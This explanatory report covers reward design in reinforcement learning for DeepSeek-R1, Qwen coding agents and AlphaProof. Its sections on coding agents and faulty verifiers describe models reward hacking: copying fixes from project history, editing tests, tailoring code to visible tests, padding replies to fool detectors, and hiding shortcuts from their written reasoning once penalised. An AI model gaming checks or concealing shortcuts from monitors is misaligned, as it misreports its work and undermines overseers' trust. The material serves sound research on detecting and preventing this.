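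DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, using DeepSeek-V3 to choose the better response in each pair. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-V3 first wrote its own answer to the prompt, then compared the two responses with that answer and gave one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". DeepSeek ran the comparison four times per pair and randomised the order of the responses, because a judge may favour a response for its position. It averaged the four scores and kept only pairs with a difference greater than 1.

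DeepSeek also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall, so that the reward model would be less likely to score responses by their length. The reward model had the same architecture as R1, with an added output for a single score. It scored only the final response, not the reasoning, to avoid interfering with how the policy solved problems.

DeepSeek trained the safety reward model to classify single responses instead of comparing pairs, and to assess the reasoning as well as the final answer. The training data consisted of 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe" according to written guidelines. DeepSeek does not say whether people or a model assigned the labels. Its list of contributions credits two researchers with leading data labelling for the whole project, but doesn't specify how the safety data was labelled. *Why Did I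 Criticize That AI Paper*, a post about a published critique of the Nature paper, makes the more general criticism that the disclosure of training data is opaque.

| Scorer | What it scored | Source of its judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher | Maths, science and logic | Reference answers |
| Test runner | Code | Unit tests |
| Language rule | Reasoning text | Share of words in the target language |
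| DeepSeek-V3 as grader | Some solutions selected for fine-tuning | Reference answers and DeepSeek-V3's judgement |
| Helpfulness reward model | Final responses to general prompts | 66,000 pairs that DeepSeek-V3 judged |
| Safety reward model | Reasoning and final responses | 106,000 safe or unsafe labels of unknown origin |

DeepSeek therefore trained the helpfulness reward model without human labels. R1 is evidence that developers can replace human comparisons for helpfulness, but DeepSeek still used a reward model for open-ended tasks, so R1 does not show that developers can do without one. For DeepSeek-V4, the company later used one model both to write responses and to judge them.

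The labels also carried some human judgement indirectly. Annotators had checked the answers to writing and simple factual questions in DeepSeek-V3's training data, and its instructions for judging described what counted as helpful, relevant and concise. DeepSeek-V3 had also learned to reason partly from the outputs of an early version of R1, so its preferences came from both people and models. DeepSeek did not publish how often its verdicts on the 66,000 pairs agreed with people's.

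### Reward hacking and the last 400 steps

The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used the general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 steps because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

A chart in Supplementary B.5 of *DeepSeek-R1* shows that as training with the helpfulness reward model continued, the reward tended to rise while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. DeepSeek attributes this to systematic biases in the reward model, which the policy learned to exploit.

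The chart shows that a rising reward did not mean a better model overall. It is weaker evidence that the responses became less helpful, because Codeforces measures programming and the reward model was scoring general responses. The policy might have become more pleasant to use while losing some of its programming skill. To find out whether helpfulness fell, DeepSeek would have needed people, or another independent judge, to compare general responses from different points in the run. Gao and colleagues used their gold model as such a judge.

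The remedy also depended on having a task with a reliable check. DeepSeek could detect the problem from programming scores, but not from the preference reward. A developer who trained a model only on creative writing would have no equivalent check, and might need regular human ratings to decide when to stop. DeepSeek acknowledges this general difficulty, and for tasks without a reliable signal it used human annotation to create examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

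### What people still supplied

R1-Zero was trained with almost no human scoring. Nobody had to grade its 5.3 million rollouts, and it used no preference labels. Guo and colleagues conclude that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. But people had written most of the questions and much of the material the verifier needed to check the answers.

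- Problems and reference answers. The maths problems came from exams and competitions, and many of the logic problems came from the web. Some needed less human work, because DeepSeek generated puzzles and turned existing programs into questions about their inputs and outputs.
- Contest submissions. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate tests. Correct submissions then exposed invalid tests, and incorrect submissions helped DeepSeek choose tests that caught real mistakes.
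- Bug reports from GitHub, with faulty code and unit tests.
- Rewritten reasoning. Annotators turned some of R1-Zero's solutions into the conversational examples that set R1's style.
- Checks on model outputs. People verified the machine-rewritten examples for the first stage. They also checked the accuracy of outputs for general tasks, where a model had written reasoning to accompany the answer.
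- Guidelines for the safety labels and instructions for the helpfulness judge.
- Supervision of training. Three researchers oversaw the final training phase and monitored how the model changed.
- The web pages and e-books behind the base model, with 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

People checked model outputs to decide which examples entered the training data. These checks are human scoring in the strict sense, even though they did not supply a reward. R1 is therefore weaker evidence than R1-Zero that training needs no human scoring. DeepSeek does not report the total hours of annotation, so it is hard to say how much human work R1 saved compared with a conventional model.

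The base model mattered as much as the verifier. In early experiments, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. The later success with Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, suggests that size was not the only obstacle. R1-Zero's base model could already solve about one AIME problem in six, so training had some correct answers to reinforce from the start.

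### Gains at each stage

DeepSeek published scores for each intermediate model. The table gives a selection from *DeepSeek-R1*, all in percent except the Codeforces rating.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (maths) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
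| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferences) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (preferences) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples made Dev1 much better at following instructions but worse at mathematics and science. DeepSeek attributes this decline to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards then recovered most of the loss on AIME and improved programming. It had little effect on preference scores, raising AlpacaEval by 5.7 points and lowering Arena-Hard by 3.8. The larger set of examples in the third stage improved instruction following and raised the score on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing benchmark, from 25.6% to 44.8%.

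The final stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points and the Arena-Hard score by 16.7, much more than any gain on these tests from rule-based reinforcement learning. The helpfulness reward model is the obvious explanation, but DeepSeek did not run the final stage without it, and that stage also added general prompts and continued the rule-based training. Programming scores improved too, so 400 steps of preference rewards did not cause the decline seen in the longer run.

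The sizes of the preference gains also call for some caution, because both benchmarks use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and DeepSeek labelled its 66,000 pairs with the same prompt format that Arena-Hard uses. DeepSeek had in effect trained R1 to satisfy a judge with instructions very like those of the test. Better evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between responses from two anonymous models. A week after its release, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model in a ranking that adjusts for style. People clearly liked R1's answers, but DeepSeek reports no such ranking for R1-Zero or Dev3, so the votes cannot show how much the reward models contributed.

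R1's reasoning results were mixed compared with those of R1-Zero, which was trained without reward models. R1 scored only 1.9 points higher on AIME, and it scored 9.3 points lower on CNMO, a Chinese maths olympiad, and 4.3 points lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most of that loss appeared in Dev1, before preference rewards were used in training, so the readable examples are a more likely cause than the reward models. This gives some support to DeepSeek's suspicion that human styles of reasoning can hold a model back, at least when there are few examples. In programming, however, Dev1 already scored higher than R1-Zero.

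There is less evidence that the safety reward model worked. DeepSeek tested R1 on 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, and GPT-4o judged 25.2% of its responses unsafe, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3. When DeepSeek added instructions designed to get around a model's safeguards, R1's unsafe share rose to 85.9%. A separate filter, which sends suspicious conversations to DeepSeek-V3 for review, reduced R1's unsafe share to 8.5% without those instructions and 4.3% with them. DeepSeek gives no scores on this test from before the final stage, so the reward model may have helped, but R1 still depended heavily on the filter.

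On larger software projects, R1 improved only modestly on DeepSeek-V3. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs, R1 solved 49.2% of the tasks, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3 and 43.2% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes the modest gain to slow evaluations, which kept it from using large-scale reinforcement learning extensively on such tasks.

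## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

By 2026, real software projects had become a major source of training tasks for coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Such projects had played only a small part in R1's reinforcement learning. An agent has far more freedom than a model that writes one short function, and it can use this to pass tests in ways nobody intended. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team on how it rewards its own coding agents, describes in detail the problem and several attempts to fix it.

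### From a merged change to a training task

Programmers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, propose a change by opening a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept the change. The Qwen Team's pipeline starts from merged pull requests that refer to an issue, such as a bug report. For each one, it separates the fix from its tests, restores the project to its state before the fix, and packages the project in a container, an isolated environment with the software the project needs. The agent receives a description of the issue. When it finishes, a script runs the tests on the project as the agent left it, and the result is the reward.

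Suppose a calendar program wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. The merged fix corrects the rule, and its new test expects 1900 to have 365 days. The pipeline validates this task by running the script twice. The script must fail when only the new test is applied and pass when the fix is applied too. If either result is wrong, another agent repairs the script and the pipeline tries again. Nobody has to label anything, because the maintainers already judged the fix when they merged it.

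This validation shows only that the tests fail on one broken version and pass on one working version. An agent that added an exception for the year 1900 would pass, but its calendar would still be wrong for 2100. Zhang cites an audit of two public collections of repository tasks, in which at least one wrong solution passed for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks.

Tests can also reject good work. The Qwen Team found one task whose entire instruction is "do-while loop", but whose tests also require two operators the instruction doesn't mention. Another task refers the reader to comments in a private Slack channel. A third is to write code that deletes a dataset, and its test requires a message containing a spelling mistake, so an agent that spells the message correctly fails.

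### Judging the tasks before training

To find tasks like these, the Qwen Team built a quality judge, an agent that explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests. It then decides whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match it. The judge assesses each task several times and takes a majority vote.

The team compared the judge's verdicts with human annotations. In the table, precision is the share of the judge's approvals that were right, and recall is the share of good tasks that it approved.

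| Version of the judge (three votes each) | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Matching tests: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| With examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| With examples and the merged fix | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

Judging whether tests match an instruction is the harder job. The percentages in the last row are consistent with a judge that approved 54 tasks, 41 of them correctly, and rejected 6 good ones, so about a quarter of the tasks it approved would have tests that don't match. The sample is small, and the versions differ by only a few tasks.

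Even an imperfect filter helped. After reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks, an internal Qwen model scored higher on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks of repository tasks, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The judge also flagged a much larger share of tasks as faulty among those that a Qwen model never solved. A developer who kept the hardest tasks, hoping they would improve the model most, would collect many that no agent could reasonably solve. Attempts at such tasks use computing power without improving the policy.

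### Shortcuts that worked and shortcuts that didn't

Even a well-matched test suite checks only the finished code, not how the agent produced it. An agent that copied the maintainers' fix therefore earns the same reward as one that found the bug.

The Qwen Team had already blocked some of the obvious ways to pass the tests without doing the task. It removed later changes from each project's stored history, since these could reveal the fix, and turned off network access for tasks that didn't need it. It then had an automated reviewer look for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour in attempts by a model called Qwen-Turbo. Overall, 59.99% of attempts passed the tests.

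| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate when present |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Changing the tests or expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Changing how the tests run | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Tailoring code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Reasoning about the grader when choosing a fix | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Looking up information about the fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
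| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |

The first five behaviours were associated with below-average pass rates, which suggests that closing the obvious routes had worked. Retrieving an existing solution was associated with a pass rate more than 12 points above average. These correlations could overstate or understate how much a behaviour helps agents pass. If agents take shortcuts mostly on tasks they find hard, a shortcut could raise the chance of passing and still be associated with a below-average pass rate.

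Retrieval was also rare. Multiplying its frequency by its pass rate shows that successful retrievals made up about 3% of all attempts and roughly one in nineteen successes. Reinforcement learning may make a rare shortcut more common if it earns high reward.

### Monitoring how the agent got there

The team's remedy was a monitor that checks each attempt's commands, network access, opened and edited files, and final code against a list of suspicious patterns. Training penalizes any attempt that matches. At intervals during training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of recent attempts, focusing on those that passed the tests or set off the monitor, and the team adds any new shortcut that keeps recurring to the list.

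The Qwen Team credits the results to the quality judge and the monitor together, but the published comparison is between Qwen-Turbo trained with and without the monitor. It averages three versions of SWE-bench:

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed and set off the monitor ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without setting it off ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
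| All that passed (sum of the two) | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Set off the monitor, whether or not they passed | 37.76% | 1.31% |

The total pass rate was nearly 8 points higher without the monitor. A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model that took far more shortcuts. Without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high while the clean rate fell sharply late in training.

It is less clear whether monitoring made the agent better at programming. Without the monitor, 62.24% of attempts contained nothing it would flag, and about 65% of those passed. With the monitor, about 61% of unflagged attempts passed. Much of the 20-point gain in clean results may therefore have come from agents doing work they could already do but had been skipping. But if agents took shortcuts mainly on harder tasks, the 65% was measured on easier ones, and 61% on nearly the full set could still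 be an improvement.

Another weakness is that the same monitor that penalised shortcuts in training also determined which results counted as clean, so any shortcut it missed would have improved the score. Frequent updates to the list reduce this risk, but a separate check, such as having people read a random sample of the clean solutions, would give better evidence.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

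An agent that loses reward for a shortcut can stop taking it or make it harder to detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

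*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Solution features that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common over the run. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably explains why mentions fell in the first run.

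If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46 while open ones fell only from 89 to 80, so the penalty would have mostly changed what the model wrote.

Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who uses the reasoning to train the model can no longer rely on it as an honest record. The Qwen Team's monitor relies mainly on actions, which are harder to disguise than words because an agent has to open a file or fetch a page to use what is in it. That makes a similar failure less likely, but penalising the shortcuts the monitor recognises also favours any it misses. The best evidence that a model is not taking shortcuts may come from information that plays no part in the reward.

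### Checking what tests cannot measure

Unit tests are little help in judging how a web page looks, whether an agent did what a particular user wanted, or whether a whole program fits the general description it was written from. *The Verification Horizon* reports a different kind of verifier for each of these cases.

For web pages, the team first had a language model grade the code and screenshots against a rubric. Across 671 tasks, the rubrics averaged about 26 items, on qualities such as function, layout and visual quality. The judge's ranking of eight models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 to 0.91 (1 would be perfect), but when comparing two individual pages, it matched the human verdict only 34% to 41% of the time. Agreement on individual pages matters more for training, even if ties explain part of the disagreement, because reinforcement learning rewards individual outputs.

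With judges that read code and screenshots, the policy soon learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. The team replaced these judges with one that tries the page out. A model plans a series of clicks, scrolls and key presses, a browser carries them out, and another model grades recordings of the result. Reinforcement learning with this judge produced better test scores, and the code stayed about the same length. The team also used it to pick the best of four attempts as fine-tuning examples, which raised a Qwen model's score from 78 to 84 on an internal benchmark that people grade.

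The second verifier was the user, in this case senior engineers at the company who had used a coding assistant in their daily work. A language model checked their replies for signs of approval or rejection. Excluding each conversation's opening request, 76.6% of more than half a million exchanges were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Engineers tended to complain when something went wrong and otherwise move on to the next request.

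The team trained the assistant directly on these reactions, making responses that users had approved more likely and those they had rejected less likely. It chose not to train a reward model on them because it expected a stronger policy to exploit the model's errors. The resulting assistant scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations, and 28.1% on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8%. Ignoring the rejected responses made the results worse, apparently because even a failed attempt contains a lot of useful code.

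This method needs no paid raters or human-labelled reward model, but people still judge the model's work. They comment on it while doing their jobs, and a language model turns their remarks into labels. This feedback is close to the reported satisfaction that Silver and Sutton would count as a grounded reward.

For whole programs, the team used an agent as the evaluator. It turned the description into a checklist, wrote and ran its own tests, and gave an overall score. Early versions often read the code without running it. Some repaired the program before grading it, or dismissed failed tests. The team measured how often the evaluator picked the best of up to four programs, as judged by the original project's tests. It did so 57.9% of the time after the first round of revised instructions and 67.4% after the fourth, but only 59.6% after a fifth round added still more detailed rules.

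Using this evaluator to choose training examples produced a small gain. A Qwen model scored 11.41 on a benchmark before fine-tuning, 21.61 after training on 9,139 randomly chosen examples, and 23.52 after training on the same number of examples approved by the evaluator. It scored 24.75 after training on all 19,050 examples, without the evaluator.

### Controlled experiments with faulty verifiers

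Researchers can't easily measure how much a faulty verifier damages training on real software, because nobody has a perfect verifier for comparison. Several researchers in 2026 therefore chose simpler tasks with an exact check, deliberately added errors to it, and tracked scores from both the faulty and the exact versions.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers. With an exact verifier, the share of correct answers rose from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random verifier errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result, as did errors that consistently rejected correct answers of a certain kind. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to reply in Chinese, and the other padded its replies with repeated words so that the language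 detector no longer identified them as English. Both models still improved at arithmetic.

Consistent false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the correct one, nearly every attempt earned the reward by about step 50. The differences in reward within each group vanished, and the model stopped improving well short of the result achieved with the exact verifier.

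Egashira and colleagues also tried verifiers that accepted any answer containing a particular word. With "Certainly", the models began their answers with the word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, so accuracy levelled off. With "python", they wrote imitation code followed by a made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The outcome depended on the behaviour that came with the word. To measure this, the researchers scored each phrase by averaging the advantages that an exact verifier would have given the attempts containing it. In the earlier group of four, where the one correct attempt had an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, a phrase found in the correct attempt and one wrong one would score about +0.58, while a phrase found only in wrong attempts would score −0.58. Phrases that were common at the start led to collapse if their scores were negative and usually to a plateau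 if their scores were positive. Rare phrases with negative scores tended to disappear without doing harm.

The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome of training poorly. When the researchers made the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the models ended up worse after training, probably because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

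Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found a similar pattern in a different task. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. The rules covered only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could determine exactly which facts mattered. One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so citing nearly every fact always passed. The model began citing about eight facts when three were enough. Its score from the faulty verifier reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

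A verifier that checked only the decision gave nearly every attempt full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing. Random scoring errors weakened the training signal. Errors that left better explanations ranked above worse ones did no harm, and in this experiment a language-model judge's errors were of this kind.

The main counterevidence is Zhang's comparison of weak and strong tests on MBPP, in which false positives did almost no measurable harm. Two other small models gave similar results. The kind of fault may explain why these results differ from those of Egashira and colleagues, who planted a simple trick that worked on every problem. The faults in MBPP's tests vary from problem to problem, so a model has no general trick to learn. A coding agent that can retrieve existing solutions is more like the model in Egashira's setup, since the same trick works on many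 tasks.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a precise condition for harm. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of those that are wrong, so that the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). If training raises p from 60% to 70% while q rises from 10% to 30%, the reward improves but correct answers fall from 54% to 49%. In general, correctness falls while the reward rises whenever

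p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

Moya and colleagues also prove a limit on detection when the verifier accepts every correct answer. The training record, which contains the answers and the verifier's decisions, would look the same whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong. A monitor that uses only this record therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, and it cannot be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also losing correct answers. The Qwen Team's monitor gets some of the missing information from a prior decision about which behaviour is illegitimate. Moya and colleagues instead use audits to determine whether particular accepted answers are correct. In their language-model experiment, a correction based on audits reversed a decline in correctness.

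Testing the verifier in advance is one way to get such information. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fed deliberately awkward answers to checkers with planted bugs. The maths checker accepted 83% of the wrong answers and the code checker 56%, while stricter versions accepted none. Ray did not train a language model, but in all 100 trials a simple search found an answer that fooled the faulty maths checker within four tries. However, when Ray tested existing open-source maths checkers, the one that accepted no wrong answers could read only 76 of 100 responses, compared with 90 for a more lenient one.

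Some evidence also suggests that checks made before training can predict what happens during it. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The counts correlated strongly (0.80) with where false positives later earned rewards. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to be too generous. Together with a short trial run, these measures predicted the type of failure but not its size, which varied between set-ups.

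All these audits need a reference better than the verifier being tested, whether a stricter program, a larger test suite or an exact solution. If running a good reference takes few resources, a developer can use it as the reward. Otherwise, using it occasionally may be enough. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using the exact verifier at one step in ten mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it at half the steps.

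### Whether a fixed reward can last

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy grows more capable, so developers must keep improving the verifier along with the model. One could object that the team's tests were too weak and its containers too open, and that a careful developer could build a secure verifier once and never need to update it.

*Multi-step SWE* is an example of careful task design. Its verifiers rebuild each program from source code in a separate container, run it without permission to read the expected results or change the reward, and in most tasks use hidden tests. Experienced engineers reviewed every task twice. Even so, the developers' own attacks on early versions succeeded in several ways. One submission stored answers to repeated inputs, which made a piece of cryptographic code appear to run 194 times faster, compared with 38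 times faster for the honest reference solution. Changing the inputs on every timed run fixed this.

That partly supports the reply, because each known attack had a technical remedy. But the benchmark has only 69 tasks, and engineers could not review a training set built automatically from GitHub with the same care. A benchmark's verifiers are also under less optimization pressure, since the models it evaluates do not train against them. Isolating the Qwen agents by turning off the network everywhere would have stopped them from fetching solutions, but it would also have ruled out tasks that need a connection.

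The Qwen Team's claim is too strong if it covers every task. The exact arithmetic check used by Egashira and colleagues never changed, and it would remain adequate for better models. In support, the team cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every possible program whether it behaves as intended. The theorem doesn't rule out an adequate verifier for a particular task, and it has no bearing on how soon a policy will find a verifier's gaps.

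For open-ended software work the claim is more plausible, though the team did not test it directly. The experiment compared training with a monitor that the team kept updating to training without a monitor. A run with the original list of patterns left unchanged would have shown how much the updates contributed. The late decline in the unmonitored run shows that a reward can work for much of training and then become misleading.

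Better tests also can't determine which methods are acceptable. A programmer who finds that someone has already fixed the same bug is usually right to use that fix. The Qwen Team counts it as cheating when a model does this in training, because the training is meant to teach debugging. The copied fix would pass the same tests as one the model worked out itself.

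## AlphaProof and rewards from formal proof checkers

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because they are hard to verify. A proof is correct only if every step is, and one theorem may have many correct proofs. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, which largely removes this difficulty. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, learned to prove theorems from the results of such checks.

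### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs as code. AlphaProof uses one called Lean, together with Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that people have already put into Lean. A complete theorem can be very short:

```
theorem odd_plus_odd (m n : ℕ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
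  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

The first line is the statement that if m and n are odd natural numbers, then m + n is even. The other lines are the proof. Two of them use the assumptions to write m as 2a + 1 and n as 2b + 1. The last gives a + b + 1 as half of the sum, and `omega`, a built-in procedure for simple arithmetic, confirms it. If the last line gave a + b instead, `omega` would fail and Lean would reject the proof.

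Each instruction in a proof is called a tactic. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) explains that Lean keeps a list of the goals that remain after every tactic, and that the proof is complete when the list is empty. Lean's kernel then checks the finished proof against the rules of logic and accepts or rejects it.

For a fixed statement, a formal proof checker gives the strongest verifiable reward available. A proof of the theorem above covers every pair of odd numbers, while unit tests check only chosen inputs. Lean also accepts only a complete argument, so a lucky guess earns no reward. It needs no reference proof, so it can score attempts at problems that nobody has solved. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, say outside checks like this are promising because checking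 a solution can be much easier than finding one.

A prover could still exploit a few loopholes in Lean. It could use the placeholder `sorry`, which closes any goal without proving it, add a convenient assumption, or redefine a term so that the statement changes its meaning. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 problem statements in Lean. To close these loopholes, the collection accepts a proof only if it uses no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and it uses separate tools to guard against changes to a statement's meaning. Lean's kernel could also have a bug, and its developers have fixed at least one exploitable one. These faults have technical fixes, but Lean cannot check whether a statement means what its writer intended.

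### AlphaProof's network, search and reward

AlphaProof treats a proof as a one-player game. The position is the list of remaining goals, a move is a tactic, and Lean checks that each move is valid. A network of about 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how close a position is to a finished proof. A tree search tries the proposed tactics in Lean, continues from the promising ones and backtracks when it reaches a dead end. This design comes from AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

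AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so a proof with three tactics earns −3 and one with ten earns −10. This favours short proofs. Lean checks the attempts, and no person or reward model scores them. Every verified proof goes back into training, and the improved network can then solve harder problems.

According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof first learned from around 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, and then generated about 100 million more.

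Reinforcement learning also needs problems, and few existed in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the company fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, a process called autoformalisation. Nature Asia (2025), in a notice about the Nature paper on AlphaProof, gives the number of formal statements as 80 million, or about 80 for each original problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, so even a false one could provide a training example.

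On a very hard problem, every attempt may fail, leaving no successful proof to reinforce. AlphaProof addressed this by continuing to train during the contest. It generated variations of each problem and trained on the proofs it found for them until it had a full solution to the original. For the theorem about odd numbers, variations might concern the sum of three odd numbers or the product of two. Easier variations provide some successful proofs, and the methods used in them may also work on the original problem.

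### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points, one short of the gold-medal threshold.

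The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while contestants have two sessions of 4.5 hours each. The comparison with a silver medallist is therefore fair only for the score.

People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, even though DeepMind's translator had produced millions of training statements. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, then marked the solutions under the contest's rules. People had also written the million original problems, the early formal proofs, Lean and Mathlib, but they did not grade the attempts from which AlphaProof learned.

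### A statement that is too easy to prove

An early definition in *Formal Conjectures* shows how a small mistake can make a theorem worthless. It was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x² + 3x + 5, but it required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial meets the condition, including the example, whose x³ coefficient is 0.

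Any theorem that begins "if all the coefficients of f are odd" therefore assumes something impossible, and a prover can derive any conclusion from it in a few lines. Lean would accept short proofs both that every such f has a real root and that none does. The contributors fixed the definition by restricting i to powers up to the degree.

Sometimes the original wording is at fault. Erdős problem 728, one of more than a thousand open questions that Paul Erdős and his collaborators left, asked for whole numbers a, b and n that meet these conditions, where ε and C are positive constants:

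- a and b are both greater than εn
- a + b > n + C log n
- a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!

If ε is below 1, setting a = b = n satisfies the conditions for large n, because both products in the last condition become n! × n! and 2n is greater than n + C log n. The corrected version considers only small ε. It also rules out this solution by requiring a + b to be less than n + C′ log n, for any chosen C′ greater than C. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved the problem in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously, although people chose what to run and searched for earlier solutions.

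### How often translation goes wrong

*Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) reported a success rate of about 25% for translating statements into Isabelle, another proof assistant. Models have since become much better at producing valid code, but their translations can still change a statement's meaning.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested translation into Lean on 227 statements from university textbooks. A GPT-5.2 agent that could read Lean's error messages produced valid Lean for 198 of them. Human reviewers judged at least 54 of the 198 (27%) to be unfaithful. One, for example, replaced a condition about loops with one that always holds.

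Giving GPT-5.2 error messages, with no other tools, raised the number of valid translations from 54 to 203. Of these, the number that two AI judges accepted as faithful rose from 45 to 127, and the number rejected rose from 9 to 76. As with CompCoder, much of the improvement was in output that compiled but was not judged faithful.

Newer models do far better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced valid Lean for 94% and 96% of the statements, respectively, without any tools. A review by AI models found one translation error for GPT-6 Astra and three for Opus 5.5, or 0.5% and 1.4% of their valid translations. The true error rates may be higher, because the review covered only translations that a judge had already rejected. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

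Human review also misses errors. Experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to *Formal Conjectures*, yet an audit of 100 statements found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven were still at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than the original claim. Across the collection, contributors have corrected 291 such errors.

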